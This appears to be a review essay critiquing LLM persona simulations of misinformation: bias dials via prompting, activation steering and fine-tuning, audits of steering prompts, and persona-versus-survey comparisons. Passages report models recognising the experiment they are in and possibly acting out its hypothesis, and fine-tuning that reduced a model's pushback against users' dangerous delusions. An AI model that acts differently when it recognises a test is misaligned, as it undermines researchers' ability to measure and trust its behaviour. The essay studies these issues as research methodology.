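A researcher chooses a target score, such as 2.6 for the framing effect. CoBRA then repeatedly measures and adjusts the model until its score matches the target. It can adjust the model by prompting, altering activations or fine-tuning (training the model further).

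With prompting, the researcher tells the model to pretend that it has the bias at a given percentage. For the authority effect, 0% means never trusting authority figures and 100% means always trusting them.

To alter activations, CoBRA first runs the model on the same scenarios with instructions to pretend to have the bias, with instructions to pretend not to have it, and with neither. It compares the activations and extracts the main direction in which they differ, v. When the persona later answers a question, CoBRA shifts its activations h along that direction:

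h′ = h + λv

The number λ sets the strength of the bias. A variant makes the shift larger when the activations already align strongly with v, so the shift has less effect in unrelated contexts.

For fine-tuning, CoBRA trains one copy of the model on biased answers and another on answers that resist the bias. It then subtracts the second copy's parameters from the first's and adds a multiple of the difference to the original model. Of the three methods, only prompting gives the model an explicit instruction when it answers as the persona, but all three start from the researchers' own description of biased behaviour.

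CoBRA's bias setting controls the test scores. Across the eight tests and four open models, the average rank correlation between setting and score was 0.86 for prompting, 0.94 for the basic activation method and 0.91 for fine-tuning. Prompting covered the widest range of scores, but in uneven jumps. CoBRA also made different models behave more alike. Settings tuned on the insurance decision kept their order on the Asian disease problem for all ten personas tested. Confirmation bias, which matters a great deal for misinformation, was harder to control. On the card-selection task, the correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.75 depending on the method.

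The index may not measure the biases it is named after. In the original Asian disease study, the wording affected whether people made safe or risky choices. CoBRA's version has no gamble. It asks whether the model prefers "200 people saved" or "400 people dying", out of 600. In the confirmation bias tests, the answers describe the bias outright, for example choosing only articles that support one's belief. A model could pick that answer because it recognises the trait it is supposed to play.

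Some of the calibration questions also contain misinformation. The authority and bandwagon tests both include the claim that the Earth is flat, endorsed by an expert in the first and by everyone else in the room in the second. A finding that personas with a high authority setting believe experts' false claims would therefore be circular.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated a numeric bandwagon setting on emotional contagion, the spread of moods from one person to another. They gave five agents bandwagon scores from 2.55 to 3.13 and showed them feeds with 0 to 15 negative posts. Each agent then wrote a post, and a separate program rated the post's mood. Agents with higher scores picked up more of the negativity. When the researchers instead told agents that they had "no", "little", "some" or "much" bandwagon effect, the groups' mood ratings overlapped with no stable order.

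Liu and colleagues say that this validates a classic finding from social science. It is weak evidence about people, because the outcome nearly repeats the dial's setting, but it is more useful as a check on the dial. The calibration used multiple-choice questions, and the effect carried over to free writing about a different subject. It could easily have failed to carry over, as the effect of the verbal descriptions did.

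Even so, the agents may simply have been copying the tone of whatever text they were shown. Researchers could test this by showing the agents a gloomy passage that did not come from other users. To learn about people, they would have to measure conformity in real participants and see whether it predicted how much those participants took on the mood of a feed.

Liu and colleagues accept that such simulations alone are not evidence about human mechanisms. They note that a higher authority score could reflect stronger commitment to a role, greater deference to explicit instructions or something else the model has learned. When researchers test interventions, a persona that scores high because it obeys instructions may respond much more strongly to a label telling readers not to share a post than a person who trusts experts would. Liu and colleagues have also tested only one bias at a time, whereas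 simulating a partisan who distrusts scientists and follows the crowd would require several. They warn that researchers could adjust the settings after seeing the results until the simulation confirmed what they expected, and recommend registering the settings in advance where possible.

### Side effects of training a slant

Fine-tuning a model on one subject also risks changing its answers on others. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) trained two models on partisan answers about one topic at a time. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 also leaned strongly to the right on science. As few as 100 examples were enough to shift a model's answers across topics.

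The training data need not be openly partisan. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, academic answers to economics questions. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Putting five of the examples in a prompt instead of training on them produced most of the shift on economics but much less of it on other subjects.

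Some of this spread is realistic, since people's views on tax and crime often go together. But models with right-leaning training also tended to choose the right turn at a fork in the road, which is not a known conservative trait. The model with right-leaning economics training gave extreme answers to open questions about social groups in 28% of samples, while the original model gave none. A team trying to simulate an ordinary fiscal conservative could therefore end up with a persona that expresses extreme views about social groups.

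In another experiment, Graham and colleagues trained the model on accurate food-safety advice written in the tone of a wellness magazine. After training, its score for pushing back against users who expressed dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Researchers who used similar training to give a persona a wellness influencer's voice might mistake this side effect for evidence of how these influencers respond to false health claims. A general ability test might not reveal the problem, because the model's mathematics scores barely changed.

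Training a model on even a harmless preference can have political side effects. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned a model to support particular sports teams and found that some of its political answers shifted for no clear reason.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*. In four models, they found that about 4% of neurons, the small units that make up a model, differed in activity between left- and right-leaning versions on all six topics studied. Copying the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning model into the original moved its answers to the right across topics. Freezing these neurons during training reduced the spread to other topics by only 20% on average. Mixing in ordinary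 training data, as Graham and colleagues tried, removed most of the spread from right-leaning training but only about half from left-leaning training.

Training a persona on real people's judgments, as Borah and colleagues do in BeliefSim, gives it a firmer basis but does not rule out such side effects. Researchers need to compare a fine-tuned persona with the original model on unrelated topics, and on both true and false claims, before attributing the persona's answers to the intended bias.

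## What happens when the instruction to be biased is removed

Researchers can find out how much an instruction contributes to a simulation's result by deleting it and rerunning the simulation. *The PIMMUR Principles* did this for a simulation of fake news, after counting how many published simulations contain instructions that steer the agents. Its September 2026 version covers 576 studies from 350 papers, all simulations in which several agents interact or respond to a group. It does not cover single-persona surveys such as the one by Choi and colleagues.

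### How common steering prompts are

The audit checks each study against six criteria, whose initials spell the audit's name. The table shows the share of studies that met each criterion, both for the 31 studies of information diffusion and misinformation and for the whole set.

| Criterion | What a study needs | Misinformation studies | All studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 89.3% | 85.4% |
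| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents write or do | 100.0% | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep information from one round to the next | 57.1% | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the expected result | 34.6% | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models can't tell from the instructions what the study is testing | 30.8% | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the result with data about real people | 69.0% | 36.1% |

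Across all topics, 91.1% of studies clearly failed at least one criterion, and only 14 (2.4%) met all six. The rest reported too little information to tell.

Missing information also affects the percentages in the table, which count only the studies that could be judged. The two percentages on prompts for misinformation are consistent with 26 studies, of which nine avoided steering and eight hid their purpose. The researchers treat their rates as upper bounds because they think a team that doesn't publish its prompts is more likely to have broken the rules. Even without that assumption, most studies would fail, since only 14 of the 31 (45%) would have avoided steering if all five that couldn't be judged had used neutral prompts.

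Misinformation studies compare their results with real human data almost twice as often as other simulations do, but they are less likely to use neutral prompts. This can weaken the comparisons, because a match with human data is little evidence of validity if the prompt produced it.

Whether a prompt steers its agents is partly a matter of judgement. The researchers gave six language models each study's prompt and goal, and asked whether any instruction pushed the agents towards the expected behaviour. A study failed if at least three models identified such an instruction. The researchers compared the models' answers with human ones on 33 simulations from 20 papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The average was a modest 0.49, and individual models ranged from 0.24 to 0.61.

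The judges also differed widely in strictness. GPT-5.6 passed 19.2% of the misinformation studies and Gemini 3.7 passed 61.5%. Gemini agreed least with the human reviewers, so its high pass rate deserves little weight. The two models that agreed best with them, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8, passed 46.2% and 38.5%. The 34.6% figure is therefore uncertain and may be somewhat too low, but those two models still flagged steering in more than half of the studies.

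### The fake-news simulation without its instruction

The fake-news simulation has 30 agents, all played by GPT-3.5, each with a name, an age and a random mix of personality traits. Two of them start with a false story. In each of 20 rounds, every agent talks to three others, summarises what it has heard, writes a short post about the story and marks whether it believes it. The result of a run is the share of agents who believe the story at the end.

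The original prompt reminded agents that people often show confirmation bias and added that "you should demonstrate a similar tendency". The researchers ran the simulation with this passage, without it, and with a reversed instruction to favour information that contradicts one's existing beliefs. They ran each version 18 times, three times for each of six news stories.

With the original instruction, 56.1% of agents believed the story at the end, compared with 32.8% without it. In a group of 30, that is a drop from about 17 believers to about 10.

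The statistics reported for this difference are inconsistent. The paper gives a t statistic of 4.35 with 17 degrees of freedom and a P value of 0.011. (The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the instruction had no effect.) Those t and degrees-of-freedom values imply a P value of about 0.0004. The paper most likely mixes two tests. Seventeen degrees of freedom fit a paired test, which matches each run with a counterpart in the other version, but the methods section names an unpaired test. An unpaired test on the printed averages and spreads gives a t of about 2.7 and a P value of about 0.011, the published figure. The difference is statistically significant on either test. The small number of stories is a more serious limit, since three runs of the same story provide little evidence about how other stories would fare.

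The story spread from two agents to about 15 others with the instruction and about eight without it, so the instruction accounts for roughly half of the spread. The paper describes convergence on the false belief as "largely collapsed" without the instruction, which is too strong because a third of the agents still ended up believing the story.

It is less clear that the instruction worked by producing confirmation bias. Nearly all the agents start without the false belief, so an agent that followed the instruction literally might be expected to resist a story that conflicted with its views. The reversed instruction should then have made it more open to the story, but agents given the reversed instruction behaved much like those given no instruction. Perhaps some stories happened to suit the agents' other beliefs, or GPT-3.5 may have treated the reminder about human bias as a cue to play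 a gullible person. The agents' written reasoning fits the second explanation, because they repeated the instruction word for word and then endorsed the story.

Without the instruction, agents often asked for independent verification, or rejected a claim because of something GPT-3.5 had learned in training. When the story was a false scientific claim, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, in nearly every run all the agents disbelieved it within five rounds. Real people who hear a rumour may not know much about hurricanes, and many won't ask for a second source.

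The re-run had no human participants, so it cannot show whether 56.1%, the lower 32.8% or some other figure is closest to what people would do. Removing the instruction to be biased leaves the model's own knowledge and habits in place, including any caution that its developers trained into it. With a neutral prompt, the result reflects GPT-3.5 rather than the instruction, but researchers still need human data to learn whether it also holds for people.

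The uncertainty matters for policy because the original study also used its agents to test official corrections, and recommended issuing them early and fairly often. The prompt told agents to be more sceptical of information that contradicts their beliefs. For agents who already believed the story, that included official corrections. The re-run did not repeat the test of corrections, so it is unknown how far the recommendation depends on that instruction.

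### Whether any change of wording would have done the same

A sceptic could object that deleting any sentence from the prompt might have moved the result by 20 points, because language models react to all sorts of prompt changes. Good evidence supports this concern.

Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, simulated a debate about free markets and planned economies with two versions of Meta's LLaMA model. To have a known right answer, they compared the agents with a standard mathematical model of opinion change. In that model, opinions run from −1 to 1, and each agent moves to the average opinion of those neighbours whose views are close enough to its own:

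xᵢ(t + 1) = average of xⱼ(t) over neighbours j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

Here xᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion at time t, and ε is the largest difference the agent tolerates. Suppose ε is 0.9 and an agent at 0.2 has neighbours at 0.6, 0 and −0.8. The last neighbour is 1.0 away, so the agent ignores it and moves to the average of the other two, 0.3.

The language-model agents read their neighbours' posts and wrote an updated opinion, which another prompt converted into a number. The original scoring prompt asked whether the opinion's direction was 1, with −1 as the alternative. Ju and colleagues reworded it to ask whether the direction was 1 or −1, which means the same thing. In the worst of four cases, which used LLaMA-2 and 20 agents who could all read one another, the share of opinions on the wrong side rose from 11.8% to 44.0%. In a sparser network it rose only from 15.5% to 18.4%. Even removing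 line breaks and apostrophes from the prompts reduced LLaMA-3's average error from 2.1 to 1.2 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

The reworded prompt only converted text into scores, so the agents may have written much the same opinions in both versions. If so, the fault lies in the measurement. A misinformation study that asks a model to turn posts into belief scores could go wrong in the same way, even if its personas stayed the same.

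These LLaMA models are old, but newer ones can be just as sensitive. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. All agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when this persona was written as a bulleted list than when it was written as a paragraph. Changing the persona's format shifted cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 point in DeepSeek V3.2. Describing the same payoffs in moral terms made agents cooperate more, while changing the format of the game's history usually shifted cooperation by less than 10 points.

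A team that tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that a persona's format is harmless. Ye and colleagues therefore want the strength of a study's claims to depend on how many such changes its result has held up under.

The fake-news re-run included a check of this kind. The researchers paraphrased the prompts, changing about as many words as the deletion had but keeping the meaning. This made agents somewhat more sceptical overall, which confirms that wording has its own effect. But the version with the bias instruction still produced more believers, by 16.1 percentage points instead of 23.3. The statistics for this comparison have the same mismatch as before. Sensitivity to wording may explain why the gap shrank, but it is a poor explanation for why the gap exists.

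### Message chains without an instruction to be accurate

An instruction can also hide an effect. The audit re-ran another simulation, in which 15 agents pass a message along a chain, as in the game of telephone. The original prompt told each agent to pass the message on in its own words "as accurately as possible". The researchers removed the phrase about accuracy in a second version, and in a third they asked agents to be as inaccurate as possible. They ran 100 chains per version, starting from 20 texts, and used a program to score how close each message stayed to the original in meaning.

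Messages drifted from the original significantly faster without the request for accuracy. *The PIMMUR Principles* adds that these neutral chains did not differ from the deliberately inaccurate ones, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.079), but that does not show that the two versions were equal. The estimated difference was larger than the one between the neutral and accurate versions (0.044 against 0.011), though much less precise.

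The neutral chains also help in judging the news-rewriting study by Maurya and colleagues, which had no chain of agents without a goal. The re-run suggests that such a chain would have lost some content too, even without personas such as the young parent or religious leader. How much is hard to say, since the two studies used different models and measured different things.

### When the model recognises the experiment

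Deleting an instruction doesn't help if the model can work out what the researchers expect. To test for this, the audit gave six recent models the instructions from each simulation, then told them to forget those instructions, infer the user's intention and name the phenomenon under study. Three models judged whether each answer was right.

The success rate was 73.1% for misinformation studies and 65.2% overall. In a pilot with 39 papers, the success rate for older models such as GPT-4o was 50.8%. The researchers conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. That is plausible, but the pilot used a different and much smaller set of papers, so some of the increase may come from the choice of studies.

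Recognition matters because a participant who knows the hypothesis may act it out. In a 1959 study of hypnosis that *The PIMMUR Principles* cites, Martin Orne found the effect he was testing only among participants who could state what the experimenter expected. A language model that recognises a test of the bandwagon effect could likewise produce the effect without any tendency to follow a crowd.

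A model can name an experiment when asked without being influenced by it, as Flint Ashery and colleagues argued about the naming game. The test also prompts the models to look for a known experiment, which an agent in a simulation has no reason to do. Because the test used models from 2026, it shows what would happen if researchers re-ran these studies today, but it is weaker evidence about the original results, many of which came from older models.

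The audit's best evidence that recognition changes behaviour comes from a simulation of friendship among three agents. According to the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory, people find some patterns of friendship uncomfortable, such as being friends with two people who are enemies, and tend to change them. The original simulation told each agent who liked whom and asked for its new opinion of another agent. All the models in the recognition test identified the theory. In the re-run of the original design, 60.7% of groups ended in a balanced pattern, and some agents cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. When agents instead inferred the relationships from conversation and described their opinions freely, the share of balanced groups fell to 34.4%. An agent with two friends who were enemies now tended to remark on the conflict and keep both friends.

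When the researchers introduced their changes separately, the ones meant to hide the theory had the largest effect, 26 percentage points. But those changes also withheld the facts about who liked whom, and agents who have to guess at a relationship may fail to balance it because they guessed wrong. The agents who cited Heider show that recognizing the theory played some part, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of having less information.

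The same difficulty affects a re-run of an experiment on following the majority, which bears more directly on misinformation. Agents were less likely to abandon their answer to a question when they learned their peers' views through conversation than when the prompt listed those views. This could mean that the agents recognized the experiment from the list, or that a list of eight identical answers is more persuasive than a conversation.

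Not every result disappeared. In a simulation of how friendship networks grow, a few agents still became far better connected than the rest after a redesign hid how many friends each agent had. The researchers chose the five studies they re-ran from those that broke at least one of the two rules on prompts, so the re-runs can't show what proportion of published results would survive.

### What a comparison with real data has to show

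Misinformation studies did comparatively well on the realism criterion, with 69.0% using real-world data as a reference. But the criterion is lenient, because researchers can meet it by comparing their result with human data or an established finding about people, even if the comparison doesn't test the claim they wanted to make.

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations and sorted the validation methods they found into five kinds: judgements by people or language models, comparisons with well-known social patterns, comparisons with other simulations, comparisons with human data, and checks of the simulation's internal consistency. They set a minimal standard for these methods. The check should concern the outcome or mechanism that the simulation is meant to explain, and it should use data from people or a preregistered benchmark. The result should also hold across several runs and, where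 feasible, across changes to important settings.

They found that many studies relied on face validity, meaning the behaviour looked plausible, or on outcomes only loosely connected to the mechanism of interest. One team built an imitation of Reddit and tested whether people could tell its conversations from real ones. Others had dialogues rated for naturalness or empathy. A single coder classified all the papers, so another reader might have sorted some differently, but the general criticism matches the audit's findings in a much larger set.

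The fake-news re-run shows why plausibility is a weak test. Agents gave fluent reasons for believing the story when they had the bias instruction, and for wanting more evidence when it was removed. A reader could find both transcripts convincing, but neither would help them choose between 56.1% and 32.8%.

A comparison with real data can fail in a similar way if it concerns the wrong outcome. The original fake-news study found, as earlier research had, that political stories spread fastest. At best, this supports a claim about differences between topics. It doesn't show whether confirmation bias made the agents believe the stories, or whether official corrections would work on people.

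### Telling a trait from a scripted result

Researchers can reasonably defend giving their agents biases, because people differ and a simulated population should too. If every agent is the same model with the same prompt, the group may agree quickly only because its members are copies. Some people distrust scientists or accept whatever their party says, and a simulation that leaves them out is also unrealistic.

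*The PIMMUR Principles* requires agents to differ as its first criterion. Its human reviewers allowed personality traits that the model judges often flagged as steering. Under the audit's rule, an instruction counts as steering if the reported phenomenon would probably vanish without it. The model judges' prompt similarly allows a persona described as open or aggressive, but not a direction such as "You should exhibit behavior B".

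Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, show how a study can include a trait without scripting its result. Twelve agents repeatedly decided how many of their 10 points to put into a shared pot. Each agent's prompt gave it a tendency to cooperate, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The researchers added or removed other parts of the simulation, such as group discussion. Because the agents' tendencies came from the same range in every version, they could not easily explain a difference between versions. One addition only asked agents what others usually contribute and what they ought to contribute, and fed the answers into later rounds. Contributions rose in all four models, by 0.58 to 1.39 points. A misinformation study could likewise vary the strength of partisanship across agents and test a correction with and without a warning label.

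The rule is harder to apply when a trait is close to the outcome being studied. "You distrust health authorities" is an ordinary trait in a study of which rumours people pass on, but in a study of whether corrections from health authorities work, it nearly specifies the result. Calling an agent "gullible" would cause the same problem in almost any study of belief in false claims, even though it is phrased as a trait. The deciding factor is how much of the outcome the description already contains, which depends on the research question.

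Reviewers who have only the text of a prompt must guess what would happen without a given sentence. According to the audit, deleting the sentence and rerunning the simulation would be more accurate, but this was not possible for 576 studies. A team with a single simulation can run it with and without the sentence and publish both results.

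## Simulated answers compared with survey answers from real people

A persona with a neutral prompt can still answer quite differently from the person it represents. Choi and colleagues tested this using three surveys, which asked 486 Americans about public health claims (2023), 377 Americans about climate change claims (2025) and 708 South Koreans about claims on their government's handling of the pandemic (2020). They simulated each respondent with 13 model set-ups, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Some set-ups produced written reasoning before answering.

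Overall, the personas were about as sceptical as the people. Choi and colleagues compared the two sets of answers using the earth mover's distance, which is how far, on average, one set would have to shift along the scale to match the other. After they averaged the models' answers, the gaps were between 6% and 15% of the scale's length. A small gap was fairly easy to achieve on the health claims because most people rejected most of them. A persona that gave every health claim the lowest accuracy rating would have been about 19% of the scale away from the human answers, compared with 10% for the simulation.

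The personas were much worse at reproducing individual people's answers. The rank correlation between people's answers and those of their own personas ranged from 0.32, for belief in the Korean political claims, to 0.02, for willingness to share them. Such a simulation might roughly estimate how many people would share a political rumour, but it would be almost no help in identifying which people would.

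### Profiles that explain too much

Associations that are weak in people's answers were also stronger in the personas' answers. The first pair of columns in the table compares the human and simulated correlations between believing claims and being willing to share them. The other columns compare explained variance, the share of the differences between respondents that a statistical model can predict from their profiles. Choi and colleagues used a form of linear regression and always tested it on respondents it had not been fitted to.

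| Survey | Belief and sharing: people | Belief and sharing: personas | Variance in belief: people | Variance in belief: personas | Variance in sharing: people | Variance in sharing: personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Climate change | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Pandemic politics | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

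Simulated personas nearly always say they would share the claims they believe and not the ones they doubt. This removes the gap between belief and sharing that accuracy prompts rely on, so a team testing such a prompt on these personas would find few careless sharers among them.

Profiles explain little of the variance in real people's beliefs but nearly all of the variance in personas' beliefs. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a persona has only its profile to go on, while a real respondent also draws on experience that the survey never asked about.

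Another part of the difference comes from the analysis, because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all 13 set-ups before comparing them with people's. Averaging cancels out much of the randomness in any one model's answers. Suppose that half the variance in a single model's answers comes from the profile and half from random noise. Averaging 13 models with independent noise would raise the profile's share of the variance to 93%. Under that assumption, the figure of 0.83 for health beliefs would be about 0.45 for a single model. This is still far above the 0.07 for people, but the distortion in a study that uses one model is likely to be smaller than the table suggests.

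The averaging matters less for another result, about respondents' personal networks (how many people they talk to, whether those people know one another, and what they are like). Choi and colleagues removed one block of information at a time from the regression and recorded how much explanatory power it lost. For the human answers, removing either the respondents' attitudes and habits or their personal networks caused a considerable loss. For the simulated answers, attitudes and habits accounted for nearly all the explanatory power, and removing the networks made little or no difference.

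The original profiles listed each contact separately, so a model would have had to infer, for example, that most of a respondent's friends were liberal. But the network still had little effect on the simulated answers when the researchers supplied such summaries or moved the contacts from the beginning of the profile to the end. Studies that use these personas to examine how rumours spread among friends therefore start with simulated users who barely take their friends into account.

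Choi and colleagues looked for an explanation in about 42,600 passages of reasoning the models wrote. Political leaning and trust in science came up most often, and contacts relatively rarely. The researchers also searched the public training data of OLMo, an open model, and found passages that link misinformation to traits such as trust in science and health literacy. Perhaps models rely on the traits that researchers and journalists write about most.

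The evidence for this is thin, and Choi and colleagues do not claim to have shown a cause. Their search returned at most ten passages per query, fewer than 200 in all, and covered only OLMo's data, so it cannot show how often each association appeared in GPT-5.1's training data. A model's written reasoning also may not reveal what determined its answer. In Borah and colleagues' tests of BeliefSim, the model Mistral mentioned the persona's education in all 36 of its explanations for one set of headlines, but it never changed an answer when the researchers swapped the education level.

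Simulated personas exaggerate the link between personality traits and discernment in much the same way. Researchers had GPT-4o simulate 336 Americans based on their answers to a 30-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. Each persona rated 12 true and 12 false political headlines that the same people had already rated. The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with discernment. The GPT-4o results come from one of four similar set-ups.

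| Trait | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Agreeableness | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.06 | 0.45 |
| Negative emotionality | −0.02 | −0.59 |

For the top three traits, the correlations with discernment had the same direction in personas as in people, but not the same size. Based on the squared correlation, which gives the share of variance two measures have in common, conscientiousness accounts for about 1% of the differences in discernment among people and about a third among personas. The personas' discernment also depended heavily on extraversion and negative emotionality, which had no significant correlation with discernment in people.

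The researchers summarised the match with a similarity score, which reached 0.87 to 0.94 out of 1 in most set-ups. This score left out the traits that were unrelated to discernment in people, so the two effects found only in the simulated answers did not lower it. With all five traits included, the score fell to between 0.51 and 0.70. Neither version accounts for the size of the effects.

The personas also seem to have varied less than people do. With the other traits held constant, each extra point of open-mindedness went with 0.24 more points of discernment in people and at most 0.14 more in GPT-4o's personas. A smaller effect can produce a higher correlation only when there is less other variation to obscure it.

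### Predicting the person or recognising the headline

Borah and colleagues report much better matches, with scores of about 90%. They tested BeliefSim's survey-based personas on two sets of human judgments, counting a persona as right when it gave the same true-or-false answer as the participant. For PANDORA, 318 people had each judged three rumours about major news events. For MIST, a standard test of susceptibility to misinformation, 409 people had judged the same 100 headlines.

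Without a persona, the models matched 88.9% of the judgments in MIST and 56.8% in PANDORA. With demographic details and the best-scoring kind of belief, they matched 90.9% and 65.6%. However, averaging the paper's model-by-model results gives gains of only 0.7 points on MIST and 1.5 on PANDORA.

The 88.9% deserves more attention than the gain, because a model without a persona has no information about the participant and can match nearly nine judgments in ten only if most people answer alike. Results for Grok-4-Fast suggest that they did so because the headlines were easy. Without a persona, Grok classified 97.7% of the MIST headlines correctly and matched 87.2% of the participants' judgments. Since Grok was almost always right, the participants must have been right between 85% and 90% of the time. Giving the correct answer to every headline would therefore have matched the participants about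 as often as Grok did with a belief profile (88.6%).

The other six models are harder to interpret. For each of the six on PANDORA, and for five of them on MIST, the paper reports the same agreement with the facts as with the participants, to two decimal places. That would be an unlikely coincidence if the researchers had scored the models against two different sets of answers.

Borah and colleagues considered whether a model's knowledge of the facts stops it from simulating someone who believes a falsehood. For false headlines in MIST, they found only a weak correlation (0.08 to 0.12 in three models) between a model's confidence in its verdict and how often it matched the participants. They concluded that factual knowledge was not the main obstacle to simulating such people. But most participants were also sceptical of these headlines, so a model confident that the headlines were false would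 usually match them without simulating anyone. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that it would fail to match the participants who believed the headlines.

PANDORA is a harder test because its participants disagreed more. Prompts with belief profiles matched 58% of judgments on the claims participants disagreed about least, but 43% on the claims they disagreed about most, which is worse than tossing a coin. Researchers need personas most for these highly disputed claims, because they cannot predict a given person's judgment from the claim alone.

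Borah and colleagues also trained models on the human judgments. They first trained a small add-on to predict how each demographic group answers the World Values Survey, then a second to predict a participant's verdict on a claim from the claim and those predictions. On new examples from the same two datasets, this version was right about 79% of the time, compared with 74% to 76% for ordinary single-step training. On a later MIST study with different participants, it was right 88% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 72% for single-step training.

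The improvement on the later study is large, but its headlines came from the same pool as the training headlines, so the model could have learned how people usually respond to each one. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that this tests the model on new participants but not on new claims. To test whether the personas add anything, one could compare them with a simpler rule that predicts the most common answer to each headline in the training data.

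The demographic-swap test gives another reason to try that rule. The researchers changed one attribute of a persona, for example from female to male, and counted how often its verdict changed. They used claims on which the real groups had answered alike, so any change was a mistake. With prompting alone, Llama-3-8B changed its verdict in a third of the education swaps and DeepSeek in a quarter, while Mistral and the larger Qwen model never did. After the two-step training, changes almost disappeared in all the models tested. The training may have removed stereotypes, as the researchers hoped, but the same result could also occur if the model now ignored the persona and judged the headline alone.

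### Why accuracy is not susceptibility

Farr, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Misinformation Vulnerabilities with Agent Personas*, count agreement with the facts as part of validation. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 eight short personas. Five were based on professions, such as a young enlisted soldier or a financial analyst, and three on what the researchers call mental schemas: a believer in conspiracy theories, someone susceptible to them, and a standard news reader. Each persona judged 2,132 headlines about COVID-19, climate change and cancer, and the researchers compared the verdicts with fact-checkers' labels and human annotators' judgments.

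In the study by Farr and colleagues, human annotators judged headlines correctly about 63% of the time. Six of the eight GPT-4 personas and five of the eight Llama personas did better. The GPT-4 personas also agreed more closely with the fact-checkers than with the annotators. These results count against the study's conclusion that such agents can serve as effective proxies for people, because a good proxy would be wrong as often as the annotators were, and about the same headlines.

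Even a direct comparison with human judgments can favor a persona that is always right over one that errs as often as people do. Suppose that people judge 63 of 100 headlines correctly. A persona that judges all 100 correctly will agree with them on 63, while a persona that judges 63 correctly but makes its mistakes at random will agree with them on only about 53. The first persona scores higher even though it could never be deceived. To avoid this, researchers can separately score personas on the false headlines that people believed, or check whether a persona predicts people's judgments better than the fact-checkers' labels do.

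A newer model may also identify more hoaxes from its training data, which would make every persona it simulates appear less susceptible, even though the people they represent have not changed.

Farr and colleagues also found that the schemas changed the personas' verdicts much more than the professions did, and they suggest designing interventions around people's cognitive biases instead of their jobs. They say they put no explicit bias in the prompts, but one prompt described the persona as someone "who believes in many conspiracy theories". That is nearly an instruction on how to judge a dubious headline, whereas "industrial worker" is not. The annotators had not been sorted by profession or by attitude to conspiracy theories, so the differences between personas could not be compared with differences between similar groups of real people. Farr and colleagues note that a closer comparison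 would need annotators grouped in this way.

Averaged over all the personas, the ratings of willingness to share looked roughly human, but they were distributed differently from people's ratings. Most personas chose ratings near the middle of the five-point scale, while people used the whole scale more evenly. The conspiracy-minded personas were more willing to share than the others.

### The same faults outside misinformation

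Results are similar for topics other than misinformation. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared answers from four models with real people's answers to two large surveys, one of social attitudes in the United States and one of values in 63 countries. They prompted the models with demographic details. They also tested a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among real people with the same demographics, a comparison most such studies leave out. They built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half.

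On the American survey, the lookup table correctly predicted 58.9% of individual answers. The best model did no better, and a simple regression on the same demographics reached 62.2%. On the international survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, compared with 17.0% to 24.9% for models that had to give a single answer. Exact matches are hard to get on a ten-point scale, but the models still did worse than the table when near misses received partial credit.

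Groups were easier to predict than individuals. When Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of each possible answer instead of a single choice, the models came very close to the overall distribution of American answers. One reason may be that single choices hide variation within a group. If 60% of a group trusts the banks and every persona from that group gives the most likely answer, the simulation will show all of them trusting the banks.

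The models also treated demographic groups as much more uniform, or further apart, than they are. Chen and colleagues measured this with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

For example, suppose four liberals rate their confidence in banks as 1, 2, 2 and 3, and four conservatives rate theirs as 2, 3, 3 and 4. The group averages are 2 and 3. Measured as a sum of squared distances, the variation between the groups is 2 out of a total of 6, so η² is 0.33. Now suppose all four liberal personas answer 2 and all four conservative personas answer 3. Their group averages match those of the real people exactly, but η² rises to 1 because a persona's politics now completely determines its answer.

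Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the simulations. For attitudes to gender roles, they explained about 10% among people and between 60% and 69% in the models. The larger models exaggerated the link with political views at least as much as the smallest one did. Asking for probabilities did not solve the problem either. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical exaggeration was about the same whether or not the prompt asked for them.

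Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to personas built from demographic details. Choi and colleagues used much richer profiles, which included attitudes, media habits and contacts, but the personas still followed the profiles too closely.

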